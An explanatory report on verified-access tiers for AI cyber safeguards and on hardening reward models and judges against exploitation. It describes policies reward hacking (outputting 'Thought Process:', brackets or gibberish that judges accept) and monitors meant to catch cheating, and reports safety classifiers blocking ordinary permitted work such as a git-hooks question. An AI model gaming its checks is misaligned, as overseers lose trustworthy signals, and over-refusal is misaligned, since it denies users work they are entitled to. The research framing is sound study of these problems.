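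### Who can get looser safeguards

OpenAI started its programme for security work in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes it as a framework based on identity and trust. OpenAI later added tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it trained for security work and made more permissive for the highest tiers. The programme now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access. It had one until October 2026, when Anthropic merged it with Project Glasswing, under which selected organizations had been using Claude Mythos to secure important software.

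| Level | Who may apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities |
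| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI varies its safeguards by model as well as by user. According to OpenAI, Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but GPT-6 Astra normally keeps its standard safeguards. Only organizations with Red approval get fewer refusals on Astra, and the specialized GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. An independent researcher can therefore have the strongest general model or looser safeguards, but usually not both. This fits the arithmetic above if the risk limit also reflects how much damage a missed request could do. A more capable model can do more damage, so the developer should block at a lower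 probability of harm.

Approval never removes every safeguard. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage at every level. It also prohibits any request that states a malicious purpose. At the Red Team level, the system still blocks attempts to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems in real time. The earlier program's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), also ruled out command-and-control infrastructure, the servers criminals use to direct infected machines.

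Security approval leaves the biology safeguards unchanged. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic had promised this kind of access in August for the professional research that Fable 5 still blocked. The drop in biology fallbacks that month came from the new classifier and its rules, so it can't be used to measure the effect of verification.

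### How much blocking disappears

Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations, to test the effect of its security tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results for Claude Opus 5.5, which made five attempts at each of ten challenges.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
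|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The 34 completed attempts out of 50 give a success rate of 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports 67.6% for the same model without safeguards, so Red Team Access appears to restore all the performance lost to safeguards on this test. But with only 50 attempts, the true blocking rate could still be as high as about 6%, or higher if attempts at the same challenge tend to get the same result.

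None of these figures is a false-positive rate. The challenges are offensive operations, which Defense Access does not cover, so most of its 46 blocks were probably intended. A hospital's security team would want to know how often the safeguards interrupt malware analysis, which Defense Access covers. Anthropic warns in its guide that approved users may still face refusals and blocks during permitted work, but gives no rate. The test also does not show whether the Red Team safeguards would catch a tester who turned to crime.

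Enrollment is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. These are planned figures, and even a count of actual admissions would not show how many honest applicants OpenAI rejected without the number who applied. Those rejections are also false positives, because each one leaves a legitimate user under the stricter threshold for every later request.

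### Checks, waiting and account security

Verified users spend time applying once so that false alarms interrupt them less. If applying takes three hours and each false alarm wastes ten minutes, a user must avoid 18 false alarms to recover the time. A full-time malware analyst might do that in a week. A programmer who meets one false alarm a month would need a year and a half, and may reasonably decide not to apply.

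Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days. In October 2026, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* promised a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews take longer. Organizations can use a lower level in the meantime if they qualify for it. These figures are targets, not measured waiting times, and Anthropic sets none for Specialized Access. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak says approval is not automatic and gives no timetable.

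The value of verification depends on keeping attackers out of approved accounts. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests from verified accounts comes from a stolen account, and that 1 in 100 of those is harmful. Theft alone then produces one harmful request per million, ten times the total assumed above for verified users. Attackers also have more reason to steal verified accounts than ordinary ones, because verified accounts have looser safeguards.

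Both companies have responded with strict security requirements. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password is not enough. Anthropic currently requires Defense users to replace their API keys, the credentials that connect other software to the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will also require phishing-resistant sign-in and stop accepting long-lived keys.

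These precautions cause trouble for honest users. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key for an OpenAI account with this level of protection may lose the account permanently. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. OpenAI once removed access from individual Blue users after correcting a technical issue in its verification process. It apologized and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

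### Who is left out

Both companies reserve offensive work for organizations. Students who want to practice penetration testing and freelancers who do it for a living can apply only for the defensive level. OpenAI also requires individuals to be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan, and Anthropic doesn't offer the program on its free plan. Small firms can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access without an established accreditation, but they need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A new firm may struggle to get that evidence if its competitors already have the better tools.

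Access also depends on an applicant's location and customers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities elsewhere, and the risk that access "could be compelled". It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. These criteria may be reasonable guides to risk, but they describe groups. A careful researcher in a country that Anthropic considers risky is rated a higher risk because of what other people there might do, and she can't change that by writing clearer requests.

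Anthropic says that it wants to reach defenders as widely as it responsibly can, and that it is working with the US government to admit more organizations in the United States and abroad. It also cites the results of earlier access, in which Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. Vetted users did a great deal of useful work with the model, but it is unclear from the count how many of those flaws they would have found with a weaker model, or how many more the excluded researchers might have found.

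### Privacy and ordinary users

Anthropic requires members of its security program to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. This partly makes up for the recall it loses when it loosens the classifiers. A filter has to judge a request within moments, while an investigator can compare weeks of activity and notice that a supposed penetration tester keeps attacking companies that never hired him. But by then he may already have received harmful answers.

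Data retention is a serious obstacle for organizations that cannot let an outside company keep their data. Anthropic's earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded customers with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic does not keep their prompts and answers. Anthropic now admits such customers if they already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and it plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control. Applicants may also have to supply a government ID and a live selfie. Anthropic says that it does not train models on these images and that an outside company, Persona, holds them.

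Security firms face a further check because they work for clients. Anthropic's approval, at any level, covers only an organization's own systems, so a firm needs separate permission for each service it sells. OpenAI allows firms to test other people's systems with explicit authorization, but the firm's clients are not allowed to use Daybreak themselves.

Verification helps much less when the classifier mistakenly flags someone who isn't a security professional. In Helton (2026), *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a programmer describes asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares code. The system blocked the request and directed him to the verification form. *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, published by Tom's Hardware, later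 collected similar complaints, including one from a user who said Claude had refused to analyze a Windows crash report. Tom's Hardware could not confirm the complaints, and a separate rule against copying games may explain some of them.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models block most security work, and says the company is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. Its guide says programmers do not need verification to review code or patch known problems. The remedy for their false alarms has to be a more accurate classifier, because verifying who they are would not make a question about git hooks any safer to answer.

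## Reward models trained against their own exploits

Training pushes a language model towards whatever answers the reward model scores highly. Every answer the reward model scores comes from that language model, so developers can't reduce errors by checking who is asking and have to correct the reward model itself.

Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways of training reward models against their own exploits. The hardened reward models better resist the exploits in the researchers' tests, and language models trained with them usually turn out better too. Reported losses on ordinary comparisons range from nothing to about six percentage points, but some of the tests behind the low figures could easily have missed a loss.

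### From preference pairs to exploits

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the better one. The reward model gives every answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into win probabilities, then gives

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and training minimizes the average over all pairs of

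loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the formula gives it an 88% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore teaches the reward model to rank answers like those in the pairs, but does little to control its scores for text unlike them.

Developers next train a language model, which researchers call the policy, to maximize

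average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance, called KL divergence, measures how much the policy's probabilities for different answers have changed, and β sets how heavily to penalize the change. Once the policy starts exploiting answers that the reward model overrates, its score can keep rising while the quality of its answers falls. Researchers call this over-optimization.

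A reward model's bias towards long answers can come from its training pairs. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in about 60% of its training pairs. If that share were 80%, a reward model could agree with the labels 80% of the time just by choosing the longer answer.

Hardening a reward model takes extra data and compute. It can also make the model give low scores to good answers that resemble exploits, and it can lower the model's agreement with people on ordinary pairs of answers. Researchers usually measure that agreement with RewardBench, a public test that counts how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Its four categories are Chat, Chat Hard (conversations with subtler differences between the answers), Safety, and Reasoning (code and mathematics).

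### Searching for high-scoring bad answers

Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, uses an attacking model to search for answers that a target reward model overrates. The attacker's own reward is

R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above the usual score for that prompt

R₁ − C, otherwise

Here R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is a second reward model's score, and C is a penalty large enough to make the bottom case always worse. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so once an answer scores above average on the target, the attacker gains much more by lowering R₂ than by raising R₁ further. This pushes the attacker towards answers that are actually bad.

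The search found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. According to human judges, between 79% and 100% of the attacks on these models succeeded.

The researchers then hardened a smaller reward model, with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary, above-average answer marked as preferred and an attack marked as rejected. They retrained the model from scratch and attacked it again. The search stopped working after two rounds. The model's score on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

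Policies trained against the hardened model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. In a simulated setting, where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher than usual. A developer who knew exactly when to stop training would therefore gain little from Adv-RM. But that knowledge requires a reliable measure of quality, and developers use reward models largely because such measures are expensive.

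Two rounds of hardening tripled the training compute, from 224 GPU-hours to 672. Ordinary training took 32 GPU-hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy, and each round of hardening added 192 for the attacker and 32 for retraining the reward model. A developer who trains several policies against the same reward model has to harden it only once. Scoring an answer takes no more compute than before, because the hardened model is no larger.

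Using many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled each other and the reward model overfitted to them.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines several kinds of adversarial training and reports similar benefits. Policies trained with its hardened reward models tended to stay closer to their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their answers to those of policies trained with ordinary reward models.

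### Giving paraphrases the same score

A reward model should give an answer about the same score after a rewording that keeps its meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench that should not affect which answer is better. The changes included paraphrasing text, adding typos, putting quotation marks around answers, and adding the comment "bad" after every line of code in both answers. Ten leading reward models all did worse, and some did worse than chance on certain changes.

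The team's remedy is an extra term in the loss. Their reward model learns from answers with numerical ratings s instead of preference pairs, and training minimizes

(r(answer) − s)² + α × (r(answer) − r(paraphrase))²

with α set to 10. The extra term penalizes any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. A language model writes the paraphrases, so nobody has to label them.

Of the methods compared here, this one has the clearest drawback. Accuracy on the original RewardBench fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points in all four categories. On the altered version, it rose by 3.2 to 4.3 points in three categories and fell by 2.2 in Safety. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples instead led to a smaller drop in accuracy on the original pairs and a smaller gain on the altered ones.

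Some loss is unsurprising, because a clumsy paraphrase may deserve a lower score than the original and the extra term pushes the reward model to ignore the difference. A model that gave every answer the same score would satisfy that term perfectly but couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

Even so, the hardened model was better at choosing answers. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt and let a reward model pick the best. They also trained policies on answers chosen in this way. Another language model, acting as judge, consistently preferred the hardened reward model's results to the standard one's, in up to 59% of comparisons.

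### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues tried to remove misleading cues without listing them. For each prompt, they borrowed answers from two other prompts chosen at random. They labeled both of the prompt's own answers, including the one people had rejected, as better than any borrowed answer, and labeled two borrowed answers as a tie. A borrowed answer can be as long and have as much bold type as a relevant one, so those features no longer predict which answer wins.

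This produced 14 new examples for every original pair, but most were too easy to be useful. The researchers ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 20 percentage points. The training set still grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

When the policy was trained against the hardened reward model, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its answers became almost 30% shorter. Much of the improvement probably came from correcting the bias towards length. ODIN, an existing method that corrects only that bias, reached 48.3% and scored slightly higher on another test.

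The table shows RewardBench accuracy before and after hardening. Wu and colleagues averaged their results differently, so only the changes are comparable across columns.

| Category | Adv-RM | RRM | Paraphrase training, original pairs | Paraphrase training, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2 → 96.1 | 97.8 → 96.5 | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 61.2 → 64.0 | 51.5 → 65.6 | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 |
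| Safety | 85.4 → 85.1 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 89.4 → 90.7 | 94.6 → 90.6 | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 |

All three methods reduced accuracy on Chat, the closest of the four categories to everyday use. The losses are small, and Adv-RM's could easily be due to chance. RRM's average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but its accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that misleading cues matter less in mathematics and code, and suggest that developers could use other kinds of reward there.

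*HARVE* (2026) removes such cues from a finished reward model without retraining it. The last step of many reward models multiplies a list of internal activations h by a list of weights w to get the score, r = w · h. HARVE compares good answers with matched exploits to find the directions in h that distinguish them. For each such direction u, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to the others, it subtracts the part of w that points along it:

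w′ = w − (w · u) u

After the edit, moving an answer's activations along u no longer changes its score. The paper reports that, across eight reward models, the edit resisted exploits better than fine-tuning did and preserved general ability. The method needs only a small set of examples and almost no compute. But if a direction also carries information about quality, the edit removes that information too. The image classifiers of Tsipras and colleagues similarly lost accuracy when they stopped relying on informative but fragile cues.

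### A judge that accepts "Solution"

For questions with a known answer, developers often replace the reward model with a checker, either hand-written rules or a language model, that compares the policy's answer with a reference. "Positive" here means correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The checker's false negatives correspond to a safety filter's false positives.

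*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the judge accepted wrong answers. The policy learned to write almost nothing. In a test afterwards, 94% of its answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:", and the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, marked about 90% of the policy's answers correct.

They made a smaller judge more robust by adding 20,000 examples of this failure to its existing 160,000 training examples. To create them, they took 20,000 questions from the existing data, had a language model write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. These sentences usually restate the problem without solving it, so the team labeled them all as wrong.

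The table shows how often each judge accepted ten meaningless answers, such as a colon or the word "Solution", across five sets of questions. It also shows accuracy on two versions of VerifyBench, a test of ordinary judging. The hardened and unhardened 7-billion-parameter judges come from the same base model.

| Judge | Meaningless answers accepted, average | Worst case | VerifyBench accuracy | Accuracy on the hard version |
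|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% | 85.3% |
| Specialized judge, not hardened | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Hardened judge, 7 billion | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |
| Hardened judge, 32 billion | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% | 86.8% |

Hardening the 7-billion-parameter judge lowered its accuracy by about half a point on the standard version and raised it by about two points on the hard version. Its agreement with people barely changed. Hardening therefore did very little harm, but the specialized judge was already resistant before it, so most of the contrast with GPT-4o comes from the judge's earlier training. Zhao and colleagues did not report training a policy against the hardened judge, which would have tested it with a search for exploits instead of a fixed list.

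More compute per judgement did not reliably help. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned in writing and took a majority vote over five attempts, its average acceptance of meaningless answers rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. For the 72-billion version, it fell from 66.8% to 50.9%. Showing the judge only the answer and the reference, not the question, worked far better in mathematics, cutting the larger model's rate from 87.6% to zero on one set of school problems. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see such questions to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

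### Strict checkers and correct answers

Hand-written rules are hard to fool, but they reject many correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on mathematical answers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a difficult dataset. For example, an answer of "180 minutes" could be rejected because the reference answer was "3 hours". *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on training a model for mathematics and code, warns that one popular checker can misjudge answers with unusual formatting and problems with several answers.

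Rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as policies improve, because stronger models solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms. The problem is worse outside mathematics, where the checkers accepted fewer than 60% of correct answers to general science questions.

To measure the effect on training, Huang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different checkers. With rules alone, its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0 to 55.0. With a hybrid checker, in which a small language model rechecked every answer the rules rejected, the score reached 57.3. The hybrid took 25.7% more training time, and longer training with the rules alone did not close the gap. On general science the difference was 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify.

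Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the language model in the hybrid on labeled judgements to make it more accurate. The share of correct answers it recovered rose from 49% to 62%, and its acceptances became more reliable. But after about 450 training steps, the policy began to output single brackets or gibberish, which the new checker accepted. The policy's best average score was 55.6, barely above the result with rules alone, and its performance then collapsed.

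The policy did not exploit the less accurate checker during training, although simple tricks such as a lone bracket fooled that checker about a quarter of the time in separate tests. The policy may have been too weak to find these tricks. A different checker, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of the main kinds of trick answer, and its scores stayed close to the true ones throughout training. It was both more accurate and harder to fool than the fine-tuned checker, so developers do not always have to choose between accuracy and robustness.

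### Random errors and exploitable errors

The effect on training of rejecting 14% of correct answers depends on which answers the checker rejects. Suppose it accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, regardless of wording. An accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, so a correct answer's average reward is a − b higher than a wrong one's. With a = 0.86 and b = 0.01, the difference is 0.85, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so the training signal is weaker but still favors correct answers.

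Real rejections are less evenly spread. If the rules reject every correct answer to some problem because of its units, the policy learns nothing from that problem. Wrong acceptances can do much more damage, because a policy that finds one trick can use it on every problem. This is why a checker that rejected one correct answer in seven lowered the score by a couple of points, while a checker with an exploitable gap could ruin the run.

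*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tests this idea on monitors that flag cheating during training. It simulates unexploitable monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating and improved the policy at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

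By their calculation, false alarms did so little harm because honest attempts still had a higher expected reward than cheating. With the 90%-accurate monitor, the expected reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The second figure accounts for the policy solving only about 35% of problems and the monitor penalizing 10% of its correct solutions.

A developer can't build such a monitor because it requires the true labels. But the result suggests that a reward model could lose a lot of clean accuracy and still train a better policy, as long as its remaining mistakes are hard to predict. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase-trained reward model fits this pattern, since it was less accurate on ordinary pairs but led to better final answers.

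### Whether the tests would reveal a loss

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs. At an accuracy of 83%, the margin of error from chance alone is about 1.3 points either way, so Adv-RM's measured gain of 0.7 points could be a small loss in true accuracy. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each reward model to keep during training. This makes the score a less independent check, because they were less likely to keep a version that had lost accuracy on RewardBench.

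The benchmark can also exaggerate losses. In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the better answer puts its result in a box and the worse one puts it under a heading. A reward model can learn to score boxed answers higher without checking any mathematics, and when Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy dropped from above 95% to 73%. A hardened model that stops relying on the box will score lower on the original pairs even if it assesses answers as well as before. Wu and colleagues therefore consider accuracy on the altered pairs a better measure of quality. This does not explain the Safety results, where their hardened model did worse on both the original and altered pairs.

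Weak attacks are a different problem, because a model that learns little from hardening has little reason to lose accuracy, as with Redwood Research's injury filter. Liu and colleagues tested deliberate exploitation by planting one stock phrase in the training data and checking how often the reward model favored answers that began with it. Zhao and colleagues used ten fixed strings that were kept out of the training data, but the sentences they trained on were similar openings. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tested RRM on reWordBench, a broader test whose changes are also fixed in advance and not aimed at any particular model.

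Adv-RM searches the hardened model for exploits but stops when its own search fails, and that search can't find an answer that both reward models overrate. Other researchers trained a policy on scrambled text, and its nonsense outscored every reference answer on a top-ranked reward model, which shows how much a less restricted search can find. If policies trained against Adv-RM eventually stop improving because they have found new exploits, two rounds were not enough. Further rounds would add 224 GPU-hours each and might reduce accuracy, which the first two did not.

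Better policies would be the most convincing evidence that hardening did no harm, but most of the comparisons use language models as judges, which can miss the same defects as the reward models. When Adv-RM attacked one leading reward model, people rated 83% of the attacks successful, while a language model with 405 billion parameters rated only 24% successful.

*ARES* (2026) repairs a reward model and its policy together. Its reward model's accuracy on a set of dangerous requests rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, while Chat and Reasoning scores changed by less than half a point. It is still hard to tell whether the repair made the reward model worse in other ways. A reward model can improve on dangerous requests partly by favoring refusals in general, and stable scores on code and mathematics would not rule that out. Accuracy on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous would be much more informative.

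None of the four papers reports a separate test on unusual answers that people prefer, which may be the most important gap in these tests. Adv-RM always labels the ordinary answer as better than the strange one, and RRM always labels a relevant answer as better than a borrowed one. These labels are mostly right, but they could teach a reward model to score an unfamiliar proof too low, or a one-word reply that is exactly what the user needed.

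## Reward models that score cautiously under uncertainty

Adversarial training needs examples of the exploits it is meant to prevent. Developers can also limit the damage from undiscovered exploits by trusting a reward model's score less when the score seems uncertain. However, a reward model's scores tend to be uncertain for any answer unlike those in its training data, including answers that differ because they are unusually good, so this caution also gives up some real improvement.

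### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of over-optimization. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

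They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. The gold score R followed a different curve for each:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

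The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the gold score is 1.25. Reaching it takes choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of 12 reaches half that distance and scores 0.94, which is three quarters of the peak improvement with less than 1% of the answers. Going too far is worse than stopping early, because at twice the peak distance the entire improvement is gone.

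Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits those methods too, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid overoptimization.

### Two cautious rules

A simple way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see whether they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the plain average of such an ensemble with two cautious rules:

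worst-case score = lowest score from any member

penalized score = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

The multiple λ sets how much disagreement among the reward models lowers an answer's score. In this invented example, three reward models score two answers, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Individual scores | Mean | Worst-case score | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
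| B | 4.0, 3.5, 0.5 | 2.67 | 0.5 | 1.47 |

B has the higher mean score, but both cautious rules rank A higher. If B exploits a weakness that two of the models share, the cautious ranking is correct. But if B is a new and better kind of answer that the third model has not learned to recognize, the developer loses the better answer, and training steers the policy away from others like it.

Suppose A is truly worth 2, and answers like B are worth either 4 or 0.5. Choosing B is better on average if more than 43% of such answers are worth 4. That might well be true of answers from an untrained policy, but it becomes less likely as training continues, because the policy shifts toward answers that some of the models overrate. The penalized rule would choose B if λ were below about 0.28.

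The rules are more closely related than they look. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three from one formula:

cautious score = −β × log(average of exp(−score / β))

Here β is again the weight of the KL penalty. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and when β is close to zero, it gives the worst case. For values in between, it roughly equals the penalized score with λ = 1/(2β). For answer B with β = 1, the formula gives 1.52, close to the 1.47 in the table. A developer who already keeps the policy close to its starting model should therefore need less cautious scores.

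### How much ensembles help

Coste and colleagues copied Gao and colleagues' method with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and ensembles of five proxies. In some experiments, they mislabeled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement between human raters. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

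Those percentages overstate the improvement. With noisy labels, answers chosen by worst-case scoring beat those chosen by a single reward model in 58.3% of comparisons, according to the gold model. Answers chosen by the plain mean won 57.8%, even though it had started to over-optimize. Most of the benefit in that test came from using five models, and very little came from scoring cautiously when they disagreed.

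Caution mattered more in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and 7-million-parameter proxies, policies trained on the ensemble's mean score won only 50.8% of comparisons against policies trained on single models, while those trained on the penalized score won 59.0%. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%. Training can push a policy toward answers on which the ensemble's members disagree. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalized score.

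### Errors that every member shares

The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether that made them too similar. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models for each task. On ordinary test pairs, the 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

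The table shows how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary one from the same policy, as scored by a larger reward model. Each ensemble has five separately pretrained members.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Ensemble, mean | Ensemble, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
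| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble beat the single model, but worst-case scoring beat mean scoring only with the smallest models on summaries. With the largest models, worst-case scoring did worse than mean scoring by 1.7 points on summaries and 2.4 on dialogue. Ensembles whose models shared pretraining helped less. On summaries, with mean scoring, five 3-billion-parameter models that shared pretraining had a win rate of 87.3%, compared with 90.0% for five that didn't.

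Even varied ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague sentence is harder to get wrong.

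Neither cautious rule can catch an error that all the models share. If all five models give a bloated summary a score of 4.0, its worst-case score is 4.0 and its variance is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way. For example, all the members can learn a bias towards long answers from the same training pairs.

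### The compute that ensembles need

Every model in an ensemble scores every answer, so five models use about five times as much scoring compute as one. In a hypothetical training run where scoring with one model uses a tenth of the compute, switching to five would raise the total by 40%. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the overhead prohibitive for large language models and proposes a single reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses one reward model and subtracts a separate uncertainty estimate from its score.

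Training extra ensemble members takes relatively little compute if they share their pretraining. Each reward model in the Adv-RM experiments took 32 GPU-hours to train, so four more would take 128, compared with 224 for one round of adversarial training. Giving each member its own pretraining takes far more compute.

Weight averaging reduces the scoring compute to that of one model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged their weights. This works because models with the same pretraining stay similar enough for the averaged weights to form a working model. In the paper's summarization tests, policies trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with policies trained on a single reward model. The averaged model is more reliable, but it gives only one score, so a developer can't use it to measure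 disagreement. Weight averaging also requires shared pretraining, which made ensembles less effective in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

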